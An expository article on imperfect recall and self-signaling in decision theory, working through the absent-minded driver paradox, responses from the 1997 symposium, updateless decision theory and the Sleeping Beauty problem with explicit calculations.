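# Imperfect recall and self-signaling between an agent's successive selves

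## Successive selves, memory and monitoring

In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if, at some point in a series of decisions, it lacks information it had earlier. Self-signaling, a term from psychology and economics, means choosing an act partly because of what one will later conclude about oneself from having done it. Both matter because anyone who acts over time has to rely on a later self, who may know only part of what the earlier self knew.

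*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the absent-minded driver, a man who sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first leads into a disastrous area, and if he misses both he will spend the night in a motel. He knows that when he reaches an intersection, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed another.

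Suppose a dieter remembers eating dessert last night but not how strong the craving was. She cannot tell whether she gave in to an almost irresistible urge or a passing whim, so she must judge from the act alone how much willpower she has and whether the diet is worth another try. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) builds a theory of self-control on this gap in memory.

### One agent as a series of selves

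The man at the intersection knows less than he did in the bar, and the woman looking at the dessert wants something different from what she wanted when she drew up the diet. Economists and game theorists handle such cases by treating the agent at each moment of choice as a separate decision-maker, called a self or time-slice. They then ask what each self will do given what it knows, what it wants and what it expects the others to do. The method makes no claim about whether a person really is many people.

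One reason to split the agent is that its preferences shift. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a stretch of time. At date τ this person ranks the possible plans by

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility of that consumption, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. Strotz took care to separate distance from the calendar. A man may prize champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason keeps its force all year. He may also prize it more as the day draws near, and then his weights move with him.

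The best plan makes λ(t − τ) times the marginal utility of consumption equal at all remaining dates, so how the person divides consumption between two future dates t₁ and t₂ depends on the ratio λ(t₁ − τ)/λ(t₂ − τ). If that ratio stays the same as τ advances, the person will confirm the old plan at every review. The ratio stays the same for every pair of dates only when λ(t) = k^t, which means discounting at a constant rate. Under any other λ, someone who is free to reconsider will generally abandon the plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Strotz called today's man "a different person with a new discount function" and compared the situation to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income of an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next one takes over. A person who foresees this can bind the later selves (Strotz's examples include insurance policies and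 Christmas savings clubs) or settle for the best plan among those that the later selves will carry out.

The most familiar departure from constant discounting is present bias, an extra weight on whatever is available now. Suppose someone values every delayed payment at 70 percent of its face value, however long the delay. Offered $20 today or $25 in six days, this person compares 20 with 17.50 and takes the $20. Offered $20 in ten days or $25 in sixteen, the same person compares 14 with 17.50 and prefers to wait for the $25. Ten days later, the $20 is available immediately, and the person now prefers it. The sums are invented, but the delays come from an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001), which Bénabou and Tirole describe. The experimenters used auctions to find, for each participant, a pair of sums that produced this reversal. Bénabou and Tirole write β for this kind of discount factor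 and interpret it as strength of will.

Selves can also want the same thing but know different things. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this idea to Isbell (1957), who treated the decision-maker as an organization of agents with the same interests, acting on different occasions. The organization instructs its agents in advance, but an agent may not know what the others have seen or done, because the instructions may have to be simple or the agents may be unable to communicate. Game theorists also do the reverse and model a team as one player with imperfect recall. In *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin independently, share one payoff, and count as a single player.

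Strotz's selves, then, have no trouble with memory and quarrel over what to do, whereas Isbell's agents agree about everything and lack information.

### Decision trees and information sets

Game theorists use a decision tree to specify what a self knows. The tree starts at a root, branches wherever the agent or chance makes a move, and ends in leaves that carry payoffs. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. The agent knows the whole tree and which information set it has reached. Every point in the set must offer the same actions, since the agent could otherwise use the available actions to tell points apart, and any plan must treat all of those points alike.

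Harold Kuhn, who set out this framework in 1953, suggested imagining a separate agent at each information set. Usually that agent is the self who acts there. The driver is an exception because both intersections lie in one information set, so a single agent represents two selves who reach it at different moments. As Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) point out in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, Kuhn's own definition did not allow two points on the same path to share an information set, so it excluded cases like the driver's.

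A behavioral strategy gives each information set a probability for each action, and the agent draws afresh at every visit. With a mixed strategy, the agent instead randomizes once, before anything happens, and follows the resulting plan to the end. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show why the difference matters with a penalty shooter who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can only get a proper shot away if the two choices agree. Tossing a fair coin at each choice would spoil half her shots, while always going left would let the goalkeeper learn to expect it. A single coin toss before the start would solve both problems, but she would have to remember the result to act on it. Tewolde and colleagues set mixed strategies aside because they would bring back a form of the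 memory that the shooter is supposed to lack.

Piccione and Rubinstein define an agent's experience at a point h in the decision tree, written exp(h), as the sequence of information sets it has reached and actions it has taken on the way to h, ending with its current information set. The agent has perfect recall if its experience is the same at any two points it cannot tell apart, that is, if exp(h) = exp(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set. Otherwise, it has imperfect recall.

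An information set can contain several points without any forgetting. A goalkeeper who has to dive before seeing the ball cannot distinguish a shot to the left from a shot to the right, but he has forgotten nothing, because his own experience up to that moment is the same in both cases.

### Three ways of forgetting

Piccione and Rubinstein give three small examples of imperfect recall, and the definition fails in a different way in each.

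The driver forgets that he has already acted. Both intersections belong to his information set, X. His experience is (X) at the first and (X, continue, X) at the second, yet he cannot distinguish the two. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, which occurs when two points on the same path fall into one information set. It need not involve a bad memory in the ordinary sense. A driver at the seventeenth exit might have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth. A reliable count would prevent the problem, but Piccione and Rubinstein do not give their driver one. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes absentmindedness by assuming that players always know how many actions came before.

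In their next example the agent forgets what it learned. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, work through a version with numbers. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees the move. It can stop and collect 2, or continue, in which case it forgets what it saw and must choose a direction. The payoffs after continuing are:

| Chance moved | Agent chooses left | Agent chooses right |
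|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | −6 |
| Right | −2 | 4 |

An agent that remembered the move of chance would always continue and match it, for an average of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The forgetful agent does best to stop after a left move, continue after a right move, and then choose right, which averages (2 + 4)/2 = 3, half a point less.

The forgetful agent's plan also partly makes up for what it forgets. The plan is to continue only if chance moved right, so an agent that remembers the plan can infer, on reaching the later choice, that chance moved right. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after a right move to −6 and 3, so that the two sides of the tree mirror each other. Two plans now tie at 2.5, one that continues only after a left move and one that continues only after a right move. An agent that has forgotten which plan it adopted does not know which direction to choose. They suggest that a prudent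 agent might stop on both sides and settle for 2.

In the remaining example, an agent moves twice and cannot recall its first move when it makes the second, so its experience at the later information set Y may be either (X, left, Y) or (X, right, Y). The penalty shooter is in the same position. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls this kind of forgetting A-loss recall, in which the player remembers her history up to some signal but forgets the action she took after it. Piccione and Rubinstein's agent has a best pair of moves, but it also has an inferior pair from which neither self can gain by changing its own move alone.

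Heymann and colleagues similarly split perfect recall into two conditions, memory of past information and memory of past actions. The first requires that a later self can distinguish whatever an earlier self could, and the second requires that it knows what the earlier selves did. The agent that forgets the move of chance violates the condition on information, and the shooter violates the condition on actions. The driver does not fit neatly under either, because both conditions assume that each self knows its place in the sequence, and he does not know his.

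### From monitoring others to monitoring oneself

Monitoring another person means observing what they do in order to respond to it. Bénabou and Tirole mention households that keep the money for food, rent and school supplies in separate envelopes. If two parents disagree about spending, the envelopes let each check on the other, and a parent who spends the school money on drink will have to answer for it. A student who lives alone may also use envelopes, but if one is short, only the student can later notice and respond.

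A later self cannot observe an earlier one directly, so it relies on memory, with help from diaries, receipts and empty envelopes. Monitoring fails when the later self cannot reliably tell what the earlier self did, or why.

Bénabou and Tirole give two reasons why a dieter may misremember her motives later, even though she felt the craving herself. The first is that people recall states such as pain, exhaustion and craving poorly once they have passed. Bénabou and Tirole cite Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), who found that patients' reports during painful medical procedures diverged systematically from their later judgments of the whole episode. The second is that people have an interest in remembering their motives favorably, and a memory of a feeling is hard to check, whereas a deed often leaves a material trace. The evidence on pain shows distorted rather than missing memories, but this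 is enough for the theory, which requires only that motives be harder to recover than acts.

### Forgotten acts and forgotten motives

How much a loss of memory hurts depends on whether the successive selves share a goal. If they do, losing information about their position or past acts cannot help them. An agent with a better memory could ignore the extra information and copy the forgetful agent's plan, so its best plan is worth at least as much. In Halpern and Pass's example, the best plan is worth 3.5 with the better memory and 3 without it. Under perfect recall, as Piccione and Rubinstein note, the plan that was best at the outset also remains best at every later information set the agent reaches, so no later self has a reason to depart from it.

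This argument fails when preferences conflict over time, because an earlier self cannot count on a later one to ignore what it knows. The dieter, for example, may have a lasting type, strong-willed or weak-willed, that she discovers only during a craving. Tomorrow's self will attempt the diet again only if it thinks she is likely enough to be strong-willed. If tomorrow's self could recall the craving exactly, it would know her type, and remembering whether she ate the dessert would add no information. The only reason for a weak-willed dieter to resist would then be the benefit of skipping that one dessert, which is too small to stop her from eating it.

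If the dieter will remember eating the dessert but not the craving that led to it, her incentives change. Eating it becomes evidence of weakness, and tomorrow's self may respond by giving up on the diet. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the fear of setting such a precedent can give even a weak-willed person a reason to resist, which partly offsets her bias toward the present. Forgetting her motives can therefore help the dieter behave as her earlier self wanted.

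The mechanism needs conflict between selves, since otherwise there is no temptation for the fear to offset. It also needs uncertainty about the person's type, since otherwise her acts reveal nothing, and it needs her to remember those acts. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people restrain themselves more when they are more likely to recall their lapses. So even when selves are in conflict, forgetting acts weakens the incentive to behave well, while forgetting motives makes that incentive possible. The incentive is not always welcome, because a person who judges her character by every small indulgence may be unable to enjoy a harmless one.

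## The absent-minded driver and what one self can control

The absent-minded driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home. His problem is about the smallest in which an agent can forget that it has already acted. He gets 0 if he turns off at the first exit, 4 if he turns off at the second and reaches home, and 1 if he drives past both and sleeps at the motel. He cannot tell the exits apart, so he must use the same plan at both.

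### A plan that fails its own review

Suppose the driver has no coin or other way to randomize. He can plan to always exit, which takes him off the highway at the first exit for a payoff of 0, or to always continue, which takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. He decides to continue and sets off.

When he reaches an intersection, he reconsiders his plan. It takes him past both intersections on every trip, so this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would yield 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while continuing yields only 1, so it seems he should exit. But if he exits at intersections, he would have left the highway at the first one, so this must be the first, and he should continue, which was his original plan.

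Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the driver's change of mind differs from the kind Strotz described. The driver wants what he wanted in the bar, and he already knew there that he would come to an intersection. They call the example a paradox because two principles conflict in it. Under the first, a person who has chosen the best plan has no need to reconsider it unless his information or tastes change. Under the second, a person should always choose whatever has the highest expected payoff given his current beliefs. The driver continues if he follows the first principle and exits if he follows the second.

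### When tossing a coin helps

Now let the driver randomize, and let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection, with a fresh draw each time. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V = 4/3. His ex ante optimal plan, the one with the highest expected payoff judged before he sets out, is therefore to continue with probability 2/3. Even deciding by a fair coin flip, which is worth 5/4, does better than the best plan without randomizing.

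This is odd, because someone who cares only about the average payoff normally gains nothing from tossing coins. The average payoff from a coin toss is an average of the payoffs from the acts it selects, which cannot exceed the best of them. Isbell showed in 1957 that tossing coins can help only when the agent is absentminded, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof.

Take a decision problem without absentmindedness and any behavioral strategy for it, and pick one information set X. No path passes through X more than once, so the probability of any outcome includes the probability of at most one action at X. If the agent keeps the rest of the strategy fixed, its expected payoff is

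Σₐ b(a) · gₐ + g

where b(a) is the probability of action a at X, gₐ is what the agent can expect from paths that pass through X and take a there (counting the chance of reaching X), and g comes from the paths that avoid X. Neither gₐ nor g depends on b. The agent therefore does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest gₐ. Repeating this step at every information set produces a fixed plan that is at least as good as the original strategy.

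In a game with absentmindedness, some path visits the same information set twice, with a different action on each visit. Suppose the outcome at the end of that path has a payoff of 1 and every other outcome has a payoff of 0. No fixed plan can reach that outcome, because a fixed plan takes the same action on both visits. A strategy that gives every action a positive probability at each visit will sometimes reach it. For the driver, that path is the way home (continue, then exit), and V(p) contains a p² term because he visits the same information set twice.

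The driver has to toss the coin on the road, because a single toss in the bar would only choose between the plan worth 0 and the plan worth 1.

An absentminded agent can gain by randomizing, as Isbell showed, but does not always do so. Piccione and Rubinstein construct another problem in which the agent does best with a fixed plan worth 1, yet on reaching one of its information sets calculates that a different plan would now be worth 1.5. The inconsistency between the agent's earlier and later judgments therefore doesn't depend on a benefit from randomizing.

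### Control over later visits

Suppose the driver can randomize and left the bar planning to continue with probability q. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction q of trips. If he holds a visit-weighted belief, he weights each intersection by how often he reaches it, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + q) and at the second with probability q/(1 + q). For q = 2/3, these are 3/5 and 2/5. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt this belief, though not everyone accepts it.

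He now considers switching from q to some other probability p. If he is at the first intersection, the value of switching depends on what he will do at the second. Suppose that he expects to follow the new p there too. This is plan-wide control, the assumption that whatever a self chooses now will also be chosen at every other visit to the same information set, although here it extends only forward: if he has already passed the first intersection, he did so under the old plan. At the first intersection, p is then worth V(p), and at the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

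[(4p − 3p²) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q)

which is highest at p = (4 − 3q)/6. With q = 2/3 this gives p = 1/3. The driver who meant to continue two times out of three now wants to continue one time out of three, and he expects 9/5 from the change, against 8/5 from keeping to his plan.

If he adopts the new plan, he also has to update his belief about where he is, because he will reach the second intersection less often. Putting q = 1/3 into the formula gives 1/2, and repeating the step gives 5/12, then 11/24. These revisions converge on the only value he would not want to revise, which is found by setting p equal to q. This gives 9q = 4, or q = 4/9.

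Judged from the bar, continuing with probability 4/9 is worth 32/27, or about 1.19. That is less than the 4/3 he could have had, and less than he would get by tossing a fair coin. So the only plan he would keep on review is not the best one.

### Control over one visit

The other possibility is that he chooses only what he does now. Under one-visit control, a self takes the actions at all other visits as given, so the driver assumes that if he is at the first intersection and continues, he will still follow q at the second. His expected payoff becomes

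[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = [4q + p(4 − 6q)] / (1 + q)

This is a straight line in p. If q is below 2/3, the line slopes upward and he should continue for certain. If q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. The only value of q that gives him no reason to depart from the plan is 2/3. Exiting then yields 4 with probability 2/5, for an expected payoff of 8/5. Continuing yields 1 if he is at the second intersection and an average of 2 if he is at the first, because he will later exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3. The expected payoff from continuing is therefore (3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1, which is also 8/5.

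The two answers differ because the driver counts the effects of his choice differently in each. Suppose he continues slightly more often than q. At the first intersection he gets 4 − 3q, the value of going on, instead of 0. At the second he loses 3, because he gets the motel instead of home, but he reaches the second on only a fraction q of trips. The net effect per trip is (4 − 3q) − 3q = 4 − 6q, which is the slope of V. A self with one-visit control weighs the gain and the loss in the same proportions. A self that also controls the later visit counts the loss at the second intersection twice, once as a result of his choice at the first and once as a result of his choice at the second. This makes exiting look better than it is, and he arrives at (4 − 3q) − 6q = 4 − 9q, which is zero at 4/9.

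The one-visit result holds for other payoffs too. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if the agent has visit-weighted beliefs, every ex ante optimal behavioral strategy passes the one-visit test, though a strategy can also pass without being optimal. The proof assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. This assumption fails for a driver who would recognize the first intersection but, at the second, could not tell which one he was at. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the one-visit test.

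### The 1997 symposium

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's article together with a set of responses. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses by whether the agent can plan before it acts and by how much of its later behavior it controls when it reviews the plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. They argue that he can control his action only at the intersection where he is, though he knows he would reason the same way at the other. He can coordinate his actions at the two intersections only before he sets out.

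Their account depends heavily on that early planning. At q = 2/3, the driver on the road is indifferent between exiting, continuing and tossing a coin of any bias. Schwarz (2008), in the draft *The Absentminded Driver*, asks how someone so indifferent could be certain of choosing 2/3 at the other intersection. A driver who remembers settling on 2/3 in the bar can answer that he expects to follow his plan and sees nothing to gain by departing from it. That answer isn't available to a driver who has to work everything out on the road.

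Schwarz also claims, mistakenly, that no probability passes the one-visit test if the first exit pays 1 instead of 0. The expected payoff calculated at the bar becomes 1 + 3p − 3p², which peaks at p = 1/2. A driver who expects to continue half the time has an expected payoff of 2 whether he exits or continues, so the best plan passes the test, as it does with the original payoffs.

It does not work for a driver without a coin, because neither of his two plans passes. If he plans always to continue, he does better to exit this once. If he plans always to exit, he knows he is at the first intersection and does better to continue. Aumann and his coauthors did not find this case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox is strongest here, because a theory of rational choice has to work with whatever alternatives the agent has, which may not include a randomizing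 device.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the way Piccione and Rubinstein set up the problem. He argues that no information set should contain two decision points on the same path, and that a modeler can always arrange this. His version replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Chance decides, with equal probability, which of them acts at the first intersection, and neither is told. If one exits and the other continues, then half the time the one who exits is first, and they get 0, and half the time he is second, and they get 4. Their expected payoffs are:

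| | Agent B continues | Agent B exits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A continues | 1 | 2 |
| Agent A exits | 2 | 0 |

If B continues with probability q, A expects 2 − q from continuing and 2q from exiting. These are equal at q = 2/3, where both are 4/3. Lipman (1997), in *MORE ABSENTMINDEDNESS*, observes that Gilboa and Aumann's group make essentially the same argument.

Lipman also credits Gilboa's version with resolving a puzzle that Grove and Halpern had raised in the same issue. In the bar, the driver thinks the trip is worth 4/3. At an intersection he thinks it is worth 8/5, so he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to call it off, even though he was always certain that he would reach an intersection. In Gilboa's version, neither agent is certain to act. With probability 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6, the other agent goes first and turns off at the first exit, which ends the trip with a payoff of 0. An agent who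 is called on to act can rule that case out, which raises the expected payoff from 4/3 to 8/5. The two values are consistent because an agent is called on with probability 5/6, and 5/6 · 8/5 = 4/3.

The two-agent game also has an equilibrium that the driver cannot use. If A always exits and B always continues, neither gains by changing, and the expected payoff is 2. The driver could achieve this only if he knew at each intersection which of the two agents he was. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. Turning the driver into two people rules out from the start the possibility that he controls his own later action. They also doubt that a driver would think of himself as one of two selves equally likely to go first.

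Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, takes a position between letting a self control one action and letting it control everything from now on. A self can change its present action and its actions at any information sets that the original plan would never have reached. The stop-or-continue example of Halpern and Pass shows why its control does not extend to later sets that the plan could reach. The best plan there is to stop after a left move, continue after a right move, and then choose right. If chance moves left, the agent would rather continue and choose left, for 3, than stop and collect 2. But the later self expects to act only after a right move, so it will choose right, and the agent will end up with −6. The earlier self cannot tell it that the plan has changed. Under Battigalli's rule, every optimal strategy survives review. The driver has only one information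 set, which his plan certainly reaches, so he controls only his present action and 2/3 survives.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this rule for teams that communicate badly, but not in general, because a person may be able to pass on an order but not the information behind it. They imagine an officer who can see the battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery. He may still be able to signal whether to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion he drew from it.

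One definition in Halpern's (1997) *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* lets an agent reconsider its plan only on its first visit to an information set. A driver who reconsiders then knows he is at the first intersection, so he faces the same problem as he did in the bar and sticks to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein see one possible rationale for this restriction. If the driver would change his plan at the first opportunity, he can infer from wanting to change it that this is the first opportunity. But they ask why, in that case, he should learn nothing from not wanting to change it. A driver who has just confirmed his plan has no grounds for ruling out the second intersection.

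Lipman doubts that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree. Aumann and his coauthors had objected that the driver would need some mysterious psychic process to control what he does at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that he will face identical circumstances at the next intersection, and ask what mysterious process convinces him that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do then.

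They also offer a new version of the paradox, in which a program computes the rational probability of continuing for any problem of this form. The driver runs it at each intersection. It gives its answer and prompts him to type Y to follow it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a stated probability p* at this and every later intersection. If the original program computes what is rational, it seems that he should type Y whatever p* is.

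Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and p* is 1/3. A driver who believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection expects 8/5 from Y and 9/5 from N, by the same calculation as before, so he types N. The only answer he would never want to replace is 4/9.

The driver can control the later intersection by ordinary means here, since typing N determines what happens there. But typing N is still a poor policy, because he reaches the first intersection on every trip. He would type N there and make the whole journey at 1/3, which is worth V(1/3) = 1 instead of 4/3. The replacement program also asks no questions, so a driver who expects himself to type N knows, when the question appears, that he is at the first intersection, where he would do better to type Y. This is the same circularity as in the version without coins. The answer 4/9 has a different problem. A driver whose plan is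 4/9 would type Y even when the program offers him 2/3, and so turn down a better plan. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. They draw the more modest conclusion that the standard model leaves too much open about what a decision-maker can choose and when.

### Does the driver learn anything on the way?

Much of the paradox comes from the thought that the driver has learned nothing new and so should not change his plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) treat whether his beliefs should change and whether his plan should change as separate questions.

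They consider a passenger in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, whatever the passenger does. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, so he puts the chance at (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3. His estimate has risen, although he was certain that he would reach an intersection.

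Suppose that at the start, and again at each intersection, he can buy a ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. He expects to lose $5 on a ticket at the start and to gain $3.33 on one at an intersection, so he should refuse the first offer and accept the later ones. He can work out this plan before he leaves, and he doesn't have to change it when his probabilities change. If he buys at every intersection, then half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winning ones. His average gain is −15 − 15 + 35 = $5. Buying at the intersections is a different bet from buying at the start, because he buys a second ticket if the car passes the first intersection.

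*Remarks on the absentminded driver* (Rabinowicz, 2003) similarly argues that the driver's evaluation of a strategy changes on the road because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected them to. In Rabinowicz's view, this only appears to create a danger that the driver will go back on his plan.

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject the premise altogether and argue that the driver does learn something. They divide the trip into two periods and combine each period with each of the three destinations, which gives six possibilities. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out one of the six, namely that it is already the second period and he has turned off at the first exit. Updating on this gives him the visit-weighted belief. Milano and Perea also let the belief depend on the probability he is now choosing, so that he is at the first intersection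 with probability 1/(1 + p). His expected payoff is then

[V(p) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

which peaks at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. They accept that this differs from the best plan in the bar, and regard the difference as what one should expect when new information comes in.

This information is strange, though, because the driver knows in the bar exactly what he will learn at the intersection and what he will conclude from it. Someone who gets ordinary evidence cannot know beforehand which way it will change her beliefs, because if she did, she would have changed them already. The driver's conclusion also lowers his average payoff, to about 1.28 per trip if he continues with probability 0.53, compared with 1.33 if he sticks to 2/3. Milano and Perea consider a driver who can bind himself in advance. If he commits to 2/3, he will regret it on the road, and if he commits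 to 0.53, he is choosing a plan he thinks is inferior. They conclude that neither seems rational.

A commenter on Wei Dai's 2009 online post *The Absent-Minded Driver* had already derived the figure of 0.53 and explained what was wrong with it. The formula gives the right odds for bets on the payoff if someone offers a separate bet at every intersection, but it is the wrong thing to maximize because it gives double weight to trips that pass through both intersections, even though each trip yields only one payoff.

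### Choosing the policy first

Wei Dai asks why Aumann and his coauthors went to so much trouble when they could have told the driver to remember the plan he made in the bar, or work it out again at each intersection, and then carry it out. Dai defends that answer under the name of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory finds the rule for turning inputs into actions with the highest expected payoff as judged from the start, then does what the rule prescribes. It does this instead of revising its beliefs and then looking for the best act.

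Wei Dai writes the driver's problem as a short program that represents the world. The program calls the driver's decision procedure at the first intersection and, if he continues, again at the second, each time with a fresh random input. It then assigns a payoff of 0, 4 or 1. The procedure computes the rule with the highest average payoff, which is to exit on one third of the possible inputs. This computation doesn't depend on which intersection the driver is at. He doesn't even have to remember the plan, because the procedure would compute the same one again.

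The post points out some advantages of this approach over one-visit control. The calculation is simpler, and it never endorses an inferior plan, as the one-visit test sometimes can. It also gives an answer for the driver without a coin, who should continue and collect 1. Piccione and Rubinstein's program is easy to handle too. Since no p* beats 2/3 when judged from the start, the driver types Y every time.

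Wei Dai found no argument against this approach in the article by Aumann and colleagues, and guessed that they might have passed over it because it was too obvious to publish or because it seemed too alien for people to put into practice.

The policy-first approach grew out of puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted what the agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. In *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, Yudkowsky notes that the driver's problem involves no predictor. The driver's two decisions are linked only because his memory is poor. Yudkowsky finds it strange to suppose that the reasonable choice could differ from the optimal policy, or that the driver should need separate reasoning to reach it.

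Piccione and Rubinstein would accept the recommendation. In their original article, they call commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior." They wanted to know why a driver who thinks carefully at the intersection should reach the same conclusion, and for them "follow the plan" restates one of the two conflicting principles without showing what is wrong with the other. The analysis of double counting partly answers this objection. If a self has visit-weighted beliefs and credits each choice only with its effect at that visit, its reasoning agrees with the plan. The conflict appears when it credits some effects twice.

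Still, the policy-first answer is easy to accept here partly because the driver wants the same thing at each intersection as he did in the bar. The plan that is best on average for him in the bar is therefore best on average for all his selves. Strotz's consumer could not settle the conflict between his selves this way, because the plan that looks best at the start is only the one his first self prefers.

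Wei Dai was not fully satisfied either. When several readers treated the problem as solved in the comments on the post, he objected that spotting the error in someone's derivation was easy, and that the hard part was finding a general method that makes the right decisions and also makes sense as an account of what the agent believes. Updateless decision theory gives the driver the highest average payoff he can get, but it never uses the probability that he is at the first intersection, which a driver at an exit would presumably want to know.

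## What a forgetful agent should believe about where it is

Philosophers call an agent's belief about which intersection it is at "self-locating" because it concerns the agent's own place in the world. Most of the debate about such beliefs has been over the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which Beauty must form an opinion but has no decision to make.

### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room shows her what day it is, and on Tuesday she does not remember waking on Monday. She knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

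Adam Elga, in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), argued that when Beauty wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/3. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the usual reasons on each side. Thirders point out that over many repetitions of the experiment, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Halfers reply that Beauty would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking.

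The two camps also differ over what Beauty should believe if someone then tells her that it is Monday. A thirder rules out one of three equally likely possibilities, so her confidence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A halfer who updates in the ordinary way starts with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each of the tails awakenings, so ruling out Tuesday raises her confidence in heads to 2/3. This is awkward because the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and Schwarz agrees with the common view that the timing doesn't change the answer. Beauty would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Double-halfers avoid this by keeping their confidence in heads at 1/2 after they learn that it is Monday.

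### Two rules for spreading belief

Piccione and Rubinstein had already written down both answers as general rules, and one of their examples has the same shape as Beauty's problem. Let X be the agent's information set and b its behavioral strategy. Visit-weighted belief gives a decision point h in X the probability

P(h | X) = P(h | b) / F(X)

where P(h | b) is the chance of reaching h under b, and F(X) is the sum of these chances over all the points in X. F(X) is therefore the expected number of visits to X, which can be more than 1 if the agent is absentminded. Outcome-weighted belief starts from complete courses of events. It gives each course z that passes through X the probability

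P(z | X) = P(z | b) / R(X)

where R(X) is the chance of reaching X at least once. It then divides the probability of each course equally among the visits on that course.

Beauty reaches each of her three possible awakenings with probability 1/2, so F(X) is 3/2 and each awakening has probability 1/3 under visit-weighted belief. Under outcome-weighted belief, heads and tails each keep probability 1/2, and the two awakenings after tails have probability 1/4 each.

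If a driver continues with probability 1/2, visit-weighted belief puts him at the first intersection with probability 2/3, as it does the Forgetful Passenger. Half of his trips end at the first exit and contain one visit, and the other half contain two, so outcome-weighted belief puts him at the first intersection with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. If he continues with probability q, visit-weighted belief gives 1/(1 + q) and outcome-weighted belief gives 1 − q/2.

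Piccione and Rubinstein defend visit-weighted belief as a long-run frequency. If the driver repeated the trip many times, it would be the proportion of his visits that were to the first intersection. They call the other rule reasonable too, and say they have no firm view about which is right. Without absentmindedness, the two rules agree because no course of events passes through X more than once.

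If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she is in a new information set that occurs once whether the coin lands heads or tails. Outcome-weighted belief, applied afresh, gives heads 1/2, so it is a rule for double-halfers. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call it generalized double halving in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Beauty has to start from the original probabilities each time, because updating her previous belief would give heads 2/3.

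### What a trip is worth at an intersection

With visit-weighted beliefs, the driver values his best plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. Grove and Halpern raised this puzzle in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (1997). The value in the bar is his average payoff per trip. On nine typical trips, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 turns off at the first exit three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times. His payoffs total 12, or 4/3 per trip.

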